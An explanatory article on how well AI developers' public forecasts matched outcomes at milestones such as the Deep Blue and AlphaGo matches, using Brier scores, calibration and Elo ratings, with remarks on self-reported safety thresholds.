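# How well AI developers predict their own systems' performance before public milestones

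## What counts as a developer's forecast, and how to score one

Companies and research groups that build AI systems often predict publicly how a system will perform at a milestone. A milestone is an event that tests the system, such as a match against a human champion, the release of a language model, or a decision on whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A prediction counts as a developer forecast if the system's makers committed to it before they knew the outcome. Developers have made such forecasts about systems ranging from the chess programs of the last century to today's language models. The forecasts matter more in practice now because AI companies judge for themselves how dangerous their models are, and everyone else has to decide how far to believe those judgments.

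In February 2016, a month before DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, both sides said they were confident of winning, GeekWire reported. Lee expected to win 5–0 or at worst 4–1, according to Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match*. DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, said that most Go players gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance and did not realize how much the program had improved. AlphaGo won four games to one, Hassabis (2016) reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. Lee was wrong. DeepMind picked the right winner, but its forecast is harder to score because "confident" could mean a 60% chance or a 95% chance.

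### Which statements can earn a score

A probability is the easiest statement to score, because anyone who knows the number and the outcome can do the arithmetic. A predicted match score also commits the forecaster, to a margin as well as a winner, but it needs a date because forecasts can change. Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* that on the eve of the match, after hearing how AlphaGo worked, Lee still expected to win but no longer expected a clean sweep. Anyone scoring Lee has to choose between the two forecasts, and ought to do so before looking at the result.

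Goals are harder to score as forecasts. In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that OpenAI Five, its team of neural networks for the video game Dota 2, had begun to beat amateurs. "We aim to beat a team of top professionals", the company wrote, at that August's world championship, and it added, "We may not succeed". OpenAI reported that the program lost both its games there. The miss is poor evidence of bad forecasting, because a team can sensibly aim at something it gives a 20% chance, and OpenAI published no probability.

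Some developers decline to predict. In April 2019, minutes before a later version of the same program played the reigning world champions, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told the audience, "We don't know what's going to happen" (*OpenAI Five Finals Intro*). The program won. Brockman's remark gets no score, even as a forecast of 50%, because someone who says they don't know may privately think the chance of winning is 20% or 80%.

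A statement of precaution announces a decision about how to prepare, though it can resemble a forecast. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of hacking ability. "High" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability defined in a company's safety policy that triggers stronger safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the next level, "Critical", for a newer model. Neither statement gives a probability, just as people insure their houses against fire without expecting one. How likely an event must be before preparation is worthwhile depends on the burden of preparing and the severity of the harm, and an outsider who doesn't know both cannot infer a probability from the decision. If a model then falls short of the threshold,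 that does not make the precaution wrong. The December post did contain something closer to a forecast. OpenAI expected coming models to continue a trend in which scores on practice hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, but it gave no figure for the next model.

The last type is a recollection. "Nobody expected this, not even us", said Noam Brown, one of the two creators of the program that beat four poker professionals in early 2017, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*. Brown said this after the win, and there is experimental evidence against trusting such memories. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel to put probabilities on fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to either China or the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They later asked the same students,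 without warning, to recall their numbers. They reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974) that about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

That bias would have tended to make Brown remember being more confident than he was, so his remark may well be accurate. But the winner of an upset also has a reason to exaggerate the surprise, and the remark contains no number to score. Recollections are useful for explaining how a team thought, but they shouldn't be counted as forecasts.

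Some programs also produce forecasts. OpenAI Five output an estimate of its chance of winning, which OpenAI used to compare possible line-ups of characters before a game. Such an estimate counts as a developer's forecast only if the developers adopt it as their own view.

Meteorologists have long dealt with the same mix of forecasts. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather-forecasting specialists, distinguishes forecasts of a definite quantity, forecasts of probabilities and forecasts in words, and matches each type with suitable scoring methods. One method for forecasts in words is to sort them into categories, such as yes and no. To do this for AI developers, someone has to decide how to categorize phrases such as "we aim to" or "we expect", and that decision is worth little if the person already knows the result.

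### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen, about 20% of those they give a 20% chance, and so on. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so a single forecast of 70% cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

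The Brier score does apply to single forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all n forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Take an invented developer who states a chance of winning before each of four matches:

| Stated chance of a win | Result | Squared difference |
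|---|---|---|
| 90% | win | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 70% | win | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 70% | loss | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 60% | win | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The four penalties add up to 0.75, an average of about 0.19. Forecasting 50% every time would score exactly 0.25 whatever happened, so this developer did somewhat better than that. The one loss accounts for almost two-thirds of the total penalty.

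Because the penalty is the squared difference, a developer gets the best expected score by announcing the probability it believes. If it believes the chance of a win is q but announces p, its expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The announcement doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A developer who believes 70% and announces certainty expects a penalty of 0.30 instead of 0.21. The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the score to encourage this honesty in rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The incentive works only on people who care about their score, and a company with a match to advertise or a model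 to sell may care more about how the number sounds.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell us very little. Suppose a program wins five of ten matches. A forecaster who gives it a 50% chance in every match is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't show which matches the program was likely to win. A second forecaster gives 80% to five of the matches, of which the program wins four, and 20% to the other five, of which it wins one. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.16, better than the first one's 0.25, entirely because the forecasts separate likely wins from likely losses. Brier likewise argued that it isn't enough to know that rain forecasts match frequencies, because the most useful forecasts are those near 0 and 100%.

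A forecaster can also be badly wrong about the level of performance but fairly good at saying which tasks will go better. In a recent example, the forecaster was the system itself rather than its developer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them all for about three weeks. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had said 50% for every problem. Its ranking was better than chance, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the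 time, compared with 50% for guessing. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

The experiment also shows that 0.25 is an easy standard to beat. Someone who had said 10% for each of those 87 problems would have scored about 0.09. Brier's own example uses a more careful standard, the score from repeating one probability based on how often it rains. It rained on three of the ten occasions forecast, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives scores twice as large as today's version. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 20%, as long-run rainfall figures might have suggested, would have scored 0.44. Weather forecasters can compare themselves with those long-run figures, but the first match between a program and a world champion has no such history, so the choice of standard is open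 to argument.

### From ratings to expected scores and back

Many of the forecasts for board games started from ratings. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number and turns the difference between two numbers into an expected score. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win worth 1 and a draw one half. Take an invented program, Heron, rated 2,700, and an invented grandmaster, Marta, rated 2,500. With d = 200, the power of ten comes to 0.316 and E to 0.76, so Heron should take about 7.6 points from ten games. That is not quite a 76% chance of winning a game: 60% wins, 32% draws and 8% losses give the same 0.76.

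In a game without draws, E is the chance of winning a single game, and the stronger side is more likely to win a match than a single game. At 76% a game, Heron would win a majority of five games about 91% of the time, if the games are independent and neither side improves or tires. A developer who forecasts "a 76% chance" of winning therefore needs to specify whether that means a game or the match.

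Running the formula backwards turns a match score into a rating difference:

d = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E))

If Heron wins 7–3, E is 0.7 and d is about 147 points. A 6–4 win gives 70 points and an 8–2 win gives 241, so one game more or less shifts the estimate by 80 or 90 points. A 10–0 win gives no finite estimate, and we can conclude only that the gap is probably large. The conversion puts predicted and actual scores in the same unit, so someone who forecast 8–2 and saw 6–4 overrated the program by about 170 points. Short matches leave a lot of room for luck, though. If two players are equally strong and the game has no draws, a player named in advance will still win at least seven games out of ten 17% of the time.

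### Limits of the evidence

Milestones are rare, so it is hard to judge whether a developer's forecasts are calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated developer gives 70% to each of five independent events. All five will happen about 17% of the time, and two or fewer about 16% of the time, so the developer will look clearly too timid or too bold in roughly one case in three. Pooling chess, Go, poker and language models gives a longer series, but calibration may differ between kinds of question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict when AI will match human abilities across the board, warns that forecasters who are calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, fuzzy ones. It adds that nobody has data on how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against the forecasting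 skill of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts across many questions.

Developers also choose when to go public. In that 2019 speech Brockman mentioned that both OpenAI's Dota program and DeepMind's StarCraft program had already beaten good professionals in private. Private tests legitimately improve a developer's forecasts by giving it information the public lacks. They also let the developer postpone a match that looks likely to go badly, keeping the failure out of the record. A company that stages matches only when it correctly estimates an 80% chance of winning will win about four in five of them, however many weaker systems it has kept private. The defeats of 2018 show that developers do not always wait until a win is assured. Still, this selection leaves a gap in the record at low probabilities, much as Khaitan and colleagues could observe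 nothing below 50% because the model had left those problems off its list. This matters for safety because the usual claim there is that a model is very unlikely to manage some harmful task, and public matches provide little evidence of how well developers make that sort of forecast.

A forecast's wording also affects how it can be scored. In October 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported that OpenAI was working towards an "intern-level research assistant by September 2026". That September, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", and Fortune (2026) also attributed the verdict to the company's own metrics. OpenAI's post defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take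 a skilled researcher a few days. It also disclosed that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. This does not refute the claim, since interns need help too. But OpenAI supplied the definition, the measurements and the verdict for its own forecast, so the result is weak evidence that it forecasts accurately.

Precise wording reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Khaitan and colleagues worked with mathematical conjectures and computer-checked proofs, and still had to throw out two correct answers that exploited conditions missing from the questions, and three more entries that were not clear true-or-false questions. Depending on such rulings, the model solved 13 problems out of 100 or 9 out of 87. The Brier score hardly moved, from 0.346 to 0.351, because there were so many forecasts. A single ruling can change the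 score much more when there are only four. If the invented developer in the table above could argue that the one loss was a win, the score would fall from 0.19 to 0.09.

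## Chess: projecting playing strength from computing speed

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a computer would be "the world's chess champion" within ten years, provided the rules let it compete. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* quotes a passage showing that they based this on their impression of how fast research was moving. The best program of 1966 played like a weak amateur, according to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995). No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. A sceptic, the chess master David Levy, predicted more accurately. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and in 1978 he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ points to 1½, as Regan recounts in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

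By then programmers had found a way to base such forecasts on measurements.

### Turning speed into rating points

A chess program of this period listed the moves it could make, the opponent's replies, its own answers, and so on. It scored the final positions with a formula called an evaluation function, which counted pieces and included features such as the safety of the king. It then worked backwards to find the move that led to the best outcome against the opponent's best replies. A move by one side is called a ply. A typical position offers about 38 moves, but a program can skip many sequences of moves once it has proved they won't affect its choice. With that shortcut, looking one ply deeper takes about six times as much computing.

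Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured what a ply was worth. He played his program Belle against itself at different depths and used the Elo formula to turn the scores into rating differences. The deeper searcher gained about 200 points per ply. Put together, the two figures give a forecasting rule:

rating gain = 200 × log₆(new speed ÷ old speed)

Under this rule, doubling a machine's speed adds about 77 rating points, and a thousandfold increase adds about 770. A developer could predict the next machine's strength from the current machine's rating and an estimate of the next one's speed.

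The rule already allows for one kind of diminishing return, since going from 100 to 200 million positions a second adds only as much strength as going from one to two million. Thompson found that Belle's gains also tapered off beyond seven or eight plies. There is good reason to expect this, because searching an extra ply or two does not fix some weaknesses. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, gave an example in a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993). A pawn that has got past the enemy pawns but has no neighbouring pawn to defend it wins some games and loses others. A program could tell which by search alone only if it looked past the point where both sides had finished rearranging their pieces around the pawn, and Hyatt's program could not search nearly that far.

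Regan points out that draws also limit ratings. If an engine can draw one game in ten against perfect play, it scores at least 5% against anyone, so no player can be rated more than about 510 points above it.

Predicting where the curve would bend was much harder. Deep Thought and Hitech, two machines from Carnegie Mellon University, played better than Belle's curve predicted for their speed. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues suggested that Belle might not have been suited to deeper searches. Murray Campbell, who worked on both Carnegie Mellon machines, recalled in Spicer (2006), *Oral History of Murray Campbell*, that people first expected the line to level off at about 2,200, then at 2,400, then at 2,500, and redrew the graph each time a program passed the mark. But he thought that progress per year had slowed by 2005.

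Campbell also co-wrote two 1990 papers that reached opposite conclusions. He and Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, reported that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world-class player "in any foreseeable time". Campbell and the Deep Thought team forecast that speed would be enough to challenge the world champion.

### The 1990 forecast

Three of Deep Thought's four builders had by then moved to IBM to build a successor. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, *Scientific American*, October 1990) predicted that the new machine would examine about a billion positions a second and play its first game in 1992. If the relation between speed and strength held, it would play "at a 3400 level", about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above world champion Garry Kasparov's record rating. The rule above also gives a gain of 800 points,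 because going from Deep Thought's 750,000 positions a second to a billion is worth four plies.

The article also contained a graph, which many readers took as a promise of a 3,200 rating by 1992. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Horgan (1996) asked why that hadn't happened. Campbell replied, "we never predicted a 3,200 rating for ourselves". He said that readers had misinterpreted the graph and that the team had carefully qualified it with conditions such as "if present trends continue". Chung-Jen Tan, the team's manager, answered that the project "did take longer than expected".

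Campbell's defence is fair as far as the rating goes, and a record from the time supports it. On 18 October 1990, Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's chief designer, described the 3,400 figure as "simple minded extrapolation" in a newsgroup reply to Alliot (1990), *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*. But in the *Scientific American* article, Hsu and his colleagues also made a forecast that was not conditional on the trend. They believed that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that other planned improvements would enable it to prevail, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Although the date was tentative, this was still a developer forecast of victory, and it came true five years after the earliest date they gave.

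Pierre Nolot, a French commentator whose remarks Alliot translated, noticed that the team's predicted rating didn't match its verbal forecast. A machine rated 3,400 would take about 24 points out of 25 from a 2,800-rated Kasparov, yet the team wrote only of a serious challenge. The most likely explanation is that the team didn't believe its own number. The verbal forecast was much more accurate, so judging the team on the rating alone would be too harsh.

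The first problem was the hardware, which arrived late and was slower than planned. In early 1993 Hsu expected new hardware "this summer". The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the first of the new chess chips arrived in September 1995 and had faults that required another version. In July 1995 the team was still planning a final machine with 1,024 chips and an effective speed of a billion positions a second. The Deep Blue that played Kasparov in February 1996 had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second.

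The team also raised its estimate of the gap between Deep Thought and Kasparov, which the 1990 article had put at about 300 points. In their 1995 paper, Hsu and colleagues put it at 350 points and added another 200 because Kasparov had studied the machine's games before beating it 2–0 in a 1989 exhibition and could exploit its weaknesses. Making up 550 points takes 2.75 plies, which they rounded up to three. They multiplied Deep Thought's speed by 6³ and concluded that matching Kasparov would require at least 150 million positions a second. On the 1990 figures, the same rule gives only about 11 million.

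### Philadelphia, February 1996

Before the first match, the team's public statements were hopeful but vague. The 1995 paper said that computers' time was "at hand" and that Deep Blue could be the machine to overtake the champion. In the week before the match, Tan expected a "very close" contest but thought the team had "a very good chance of winning" (*IBM supercomputer to take on world chess champion Kasparov*). During the match, most chess experts told The Daily Pennsylvanian that computers were still five to ten years from beating the top players, while Tan said "it could be this week" (*Kasparov should beat computer*, 1996).

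Deep Blue won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning champion at normal tournament speed, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. Tan was wrong that the match would be close, though it was tied 2–2 after four games. The forecast of "a very good chance" is too vague to judge right or wrong.

Three weeks after the loss, Campbell told Horgan he had been sure beforehand that the machine would be "as good as Kasparov", and Tan said the goal had been to play at about 2,800. These statements are more believable because they agree with what Tan said beforehand, but they are recollections, and Tan's is about a goal. Campbell also said it had been hard to see how the machine and Kasparov would match up because their strengths were so different.

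The team had little evidence on which to base a forecast. The chips used in the match arrived about three weeks before it. According to Chabris, in *The Last Human Champion?*, the programmers got the whole machine running about two weeks before the match and had time for one semiformal test game, and the program still failed about once every four hours. A smaller version with 24 chips had scored 2½ points out of six in secret matches against three American grandmasters. That result was reason to doubt the 1995 paper's suggestion that it was "conceivable" that a system with eight chips could match an unprepared Kasparov. The team had become cautious about speed, however. Three months before the match it had forecast 50 million positions a second, and by Chabris's account the machine reached about 100 million.

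Predictions by outside experts ranged from 4–2 for the machine to 6–0 for Kasparov, Chabris reported. The chess columnist of The Spectator (1997) had forecast the exact score. According to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017), Kasparov wrote much later that he had predicted the same score, but this is another recollection.

### New York, May 1997

In January 1997, four months before the rematch, Discover's *Deeper Blue?* reported that the team thought it had a better chance this time. "This time I have very high confidence that we will do very well", Tan said. Tan did not explicitly predict a win or give a probability or score, but the statement was stronger than the one from 1996.

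The reasons behind it had little to do with the earlier extrapolation from speed to rating. After Philadelphia the team decided that Deep Blue searched well enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, Campbell and colleagues reported. A grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, played the machine almost daily and pointed out its mistakes. Before the rematch, the smaller version beat two more grandmasters by 1½–½ each. These matches totaled only four games, but the result was clearly better than the one before the first match. The team had kept these preparations secret.

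The team's speed forecasts were less reliable. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, thought in 1996 that the next machine might search up to five times faster. Tan told Discover that the team would not try to make it faster. IBM then more than doubled the number of chips, and the machine averaged 126 million positions a second on its longer searches, between 1.3 and 2.5 times the earlier speed.

*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. The Spectator's columnist stood by a prediction of 4–2 to Kasparov. Deep Blue won 3½–2½. Kasparov had won the last two games in Philadelphia, had just dominated an elite tournament and had reached a record rating of 2,820. These results were reasonable grounds for a forecast about him, but the experts knew little about how the machine had changed.

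### How little six games can establish

Under the Elo formula, Deep Blue's score of 2 out of 6 in 1996 implies that it was about 120 Elo points weaker than Kasparov, and its 3½ out of 6 in 1997 that it was about 58 points stronger. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the machine improved by almost 180 points relative to Kasparov in 15 months.

Six games are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose two players are exactly equal, and each game has a one-third chance of a win for either side and a one-third chance of a draw. (Five of the twelve games in the two matches were draws.) Each player will then score two points or fewer 23% of the time, and 3½ or more 40% of the time. Both results are therefore compatible with a machine as strong as Kasparov. By the same calculation, even if Campbell's belief in 1996 was right, the machine had only about a 40% chance of winning the match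 outright.

A forecast of a 4–2 win for Kasparov implies that he was 120 rating points stronger than Deep Blue. Even if he was, Deep Blue had about a 9% chance of winning the 1997 match. Its win was more than four times as likely if the players were equal, so the result is evidence, but not proof, that the experts of 1997 had overrated Kasparov.

Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed to be a draw. If he had drawn it and the other games had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3 and the implied rating difference would have been zero. He lost the sixth game in 19 moves after a well-known opening blunder. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that he had played better chess overall but failed to convert his chances, and they concluded that the match didn't show that the machine was better than the best humans.

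Individual moves provide more data than results do. Regan used a later chess engine to rate the play in each match by how closely the moves agreed with the engine's preferences. Deep Blue's rating was about 2,915 in 1996 and 2,850 in 1997, and Kasparov's was about 2,610 and 2,585. The margins of error are around 200 points for Deep Blue and 250 for Kasparov, so these figures do not show that Deep Blue got worse. The method may also favour machines, because it measures similarity to another machine. It rated Deep Blue about 300 points above Kasparov in the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost 4–2.

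### Whose forecasts came closest

After the match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions and compared people's guesses with extrapolations from positions searched per second and from rating gained per year. Levy, the chess master who had won the bet against computers, placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Six games support this more cautious ranking better than the claim that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov.

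The speed method can be checked by applying the team's rule to the speeds that Deep Blue actually reached. The figures below are rating differences from Kasparov, with a plus sign where the machine is stronger:

| Match | Positions a second | Using the 1990 gap | Using the 1995 gap | Implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 50–100 million | +170 to +245 | −125 to −45 | −120 |
| 1997 | 126 million | +270 | −20 | +58 |

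The 1995 projection was accurate, given the uncertainty in the match scores, while the 1990 projection was far too optimistic. Both assume 200 points per ply, so the improvement came entirely from a less optimistic estimate of the team's starting point. Rounding up to three plies made the 1995 projection look slightly better than it was. Without the rounding, it would have put equality at just under 100 million positions a second. It also leaves out the work on the evaluation function, which may be why the 1997 machine did better than its speed suggested.

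Forecasts of the date are easier to compare, because the match happened in 1997. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, Levy and Monty Newborn asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a computer would be able to defeat the world champion. A participant in the discussion in Phelps listed some of the answers, along with the result of extending a graph of programs' ratings over time, which Levy had done in 1986:

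| Forecast | Made in | Predicted year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | by 1968 | 29 years early |
| Levy's graph of ratings by year | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman, chess master | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Robert Hyatt | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
| Median of the survey | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late |
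| David Levy | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | "perhaps as soon as 1992" | 5 years early |

Kaufman came closest of the people named. Hsu, who was building the machine, did no better than the median respondent and erred in the opposite direction. The graph of ratings by year predicted the date more accurately than the 1990 speed forecast because it didn't depend on anyone finishing a chip on time. The speed method was more useful for estimating the machine's strength once it existed. These gaps of two or three years mean little, since the survey question didn't specify whether "defeat" meant a single game, in which case the right answer was 1996, or a match.

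Levy's own guess was 20 years later than the date projected by Levy's graph, and much less accurate. Hyatt's forecast also became less accurate. By 1993, Hyatt thought 2010 to 2020 was more likely than 2000 because of the problem of the undefended pawn. Hyatt was right that search could not make such judgements, but four years later a team with a grandmaster's help and a chip that could hold 8,000 features had improved its machine's judgement enough to win.

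## Go: rating a program by games against itself

Computing speed, the starting point for the chess forecasts, was a poor guide to AlphaGo's strength. The version that played Lee Sedol examined about 100,000 moves a second, compared with 100 million for Deep Blue (Okun 2017, *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*). AlphaGo compensated with neural networks trained to select promising moves and evaluate positions. DeepMind therefore had to measure each new version's strength by having it play games.

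AlphaGo had two kinds of network. The policy network, which was first trained to predict the moves of strong human players, gave each possible next move a probability. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. A tree search explored sequences of moves, as in a chess program, using the networks to select moves to explore and to score the resulting positions.

This program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, which left DeepMind five months to improve it before the match with Lee. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the changes. The team made the networks larger, trained them for longer and ran them on faster chips. It also retrained the value network several times on games from self-play, in which a program plays copies or earlier versions of itself.

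DeepMind had new versions of AlphaGo play old ones and used the results to calculate an Elo rating for each. Silver and colleagues described one such procedure for a later program, AlphaGo Zero, in which each candidate played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. DeepMind also tested its versions with handicaps, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones. Okun reported that the version that played Lee could give three stones to the version that had beaten Fan Hui.

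### Connecting the ratings to human players

Games between versions of a program determine only the differences between their ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every version's rating would leave the predicted results unchanged, so nobody can compare the versions with humans until some of them have played humans. Before March 2016, the main link between AlphaGo's ratings and human ratings was its 5–0 win over Fan Hui. That link was weak because a 5–0 score gives no finite estimate of a rating difference and because Fan Hui was a much weaker player than Lee. The evidence for AlphaGo's progress after October 2015 came from games against other versions of itself.

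Games between versions of a program can exaggerate its progress. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said in an online question session in October 2017 that self-play had made AlphaGo "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself" (reproduced in the Go forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released*). Suppose each of five successive versions of a hypothetical program beats the one before it in 76% of games. Under the Elo formula, each version gains 200 points, for a total of 1,000. If 80 points of each gain come from exploiting the previous version's habits and don't help against a human, the real improvement is 600 points, but games between the versions would not reveal the difference.

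Self-play can also leave shared weaknesses untested. If all the versions misjudge the same kind of position, none of them will exploit another's mistake, and the weakness won't lower their ratings. Ken Thompson's estimate of 200 rating points per ply in chess came from the same sort of test, so it could have had the same bias.

DeepMind's later figures give a rough estimate of how much self-play inflated AlphaGo's rating. Soon after the match, DeepMind showed a chart rating the version that had played Lee at about 4,500. It cautioned in its slides that the ratings were based on self-play. For the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues added the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee to the calculation, because otherwise AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". On that scale, the Lee version was rated 3,739 and the Fan Hui version 3,144. The gain over the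 five months was 595 points, whereas the chart implied more than 1,300. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2017 ratings came from games at five seconds a move. Nobody could have used the lower rating to forecast the Lee match, since it depended on the result.

### What people expected

DeepMind published its account of the Fan Hui match on 27 January 2016. Professional players studied the games and gave AlphaGo a 5–10% chance of winning each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. In February, Hassabis quoted a figure of less than 5%, but it isn't clear whether this referred to a game or the match. The difference is large, because a program with a 10% chance in each game has less than a 1% chance of winning at least three out of five.

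In February, Lee forecast that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. A 4–1 win would have implied that he was about 240 rating points stronger than AlphaGo. AlphaGo won 4–1 instead, which implied the reverse, so even his more cautious forecast was wrong by about 480 points. His general assessment of the program was better. Engadget reported that he thought AlphaGo was only slightly less skilled than he was, and that he wouldn't be surprised to lose to it within a couple of years. This is hard to reconcile with his 5–0 forecast, because a clean sweep would be as likely as not only if he had an 87% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 330 points.

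Outsiders who knew less about Go disagreed with each other. GeekWire reported that in mid-February, forecasters on Good Judgment's public website gave AlphaGo slightly more than a 50% chance of winning, while the odds on BitBet, a betting site, had shifted back and forth before favouring Lee. Because AlphaGo won, a forecast that gave it a 5% chance of winning the match gets a Brier score of 0.90, and the Good Judgment forecast gets a little under 0.25.

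One superforecaster explained a forecast of 5% in a discussion on Good Judgment Open. The forecaster thought Fan Hui would be very lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, and noted that chess programs had taken nine years to go from first beating an international master to beating Kasparov. The forecaster also accepted the professional player Myungwan Kim's argument that AlphaGo would stop improving if it kept playing mostly against itself. This argument was the crux of the disagreement, and it proved wrong, at least over those five months.

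Another participant replied that if DeepMind thought its chance was only 5%, it would be odd for the company to offer a million-dollar prize and to choose a date in March when it could have waited until April or May. The date was the better argument, because a company as rich as Google might risk a million dollars for the publicity alone but had little reason to hurry into a match it expected to lose. The superforecaster did not want "to read too much into the DeepMind team's actions" and stayed at 5–10%.

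### What the ratings would have predicted

After DeepMind released its chart, members of a Go forum compared it with the match result in the thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!* One member, Uberdude, took Lee's rating to be 3,500. The table uses that figure and the Elo formula to show what various ratings for AlphaGo would have implied, assuming the games were independent and neither player's strength changed.

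| AlphaGo's rating | Basis | Chance of winning a game | Chance of winning the match | Chance of winning exactly 4–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,144 | Version that beat Fan Hui | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3,500 | Equal to Lee | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 3,739 | 2017 rating, using human matches | 80% | 94% | 41% |
| 4,000 | Uberdude's example | 95% | 99.9% | 21% |
| 4,500 | Chart based on self-play | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 1.6% |

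The professionals' forecast of 5–10% per game was about right for the program they had seen, but they wrongly assumed that it would change little in five months. DeepMind used the match score to calculate the rating of 3,739, so the almost perfect fit between the two doesn't test the rating.

Uberdude concluded from Lee's one win that AlphaGo didn't look like a 4,000-rated player, let alone a 4,500-rated one. The claim about 4,000 is too strong, since a program with that rating would win 4–1 about a fifth of the time. The result is stronger evidence against 4,500, because a program with that rating would win 4–1 only 1.6% of the time. But another member thought Lee's rating on DeepMind's chart should be 3,800 or more, and at 3,800 that chance rises to 8%.

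### How sure DeepMind was

DeepMind's self-play ratings implied an almost certain win, but its statements before the match were more guarded. In January 2016 Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's programmers, wrote in an online discussion group that the match would show "whether we finally have a Go program that is stronger than any human". On the eve of the match, Korea JoongAng Daily quoted Hassabis as saying, "We need to see if there is any weakness we don't know about."

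Chris Maddison, a doctoral student who had worked on AlphaGo, told the University of Toronto after the match that the Fan Hui games had served as "an anchor" for the program's strength in October. The team did not know how strong the March version was against a player like Lee, Maddison said, but internal tests had given the team "confidence in our chances". Maddison already knew that AlphaGo had won, but this account agrees with what Huang and Hassabis said before the match.

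Doubt about the anchor could have justified a forecast as low as 50%, even with excellent test results. Suppose the team had thought that either all of the self-play gain would carry over to games against Lee or none of it would, with equal probability. In the table, AlphaGo's chance of winning the match is nearly 100% with the full gain (a rating of 4,500) and 1% with none (3,144). The team's forecast would have been the average, about 50%, even though it expected one side to win easily.

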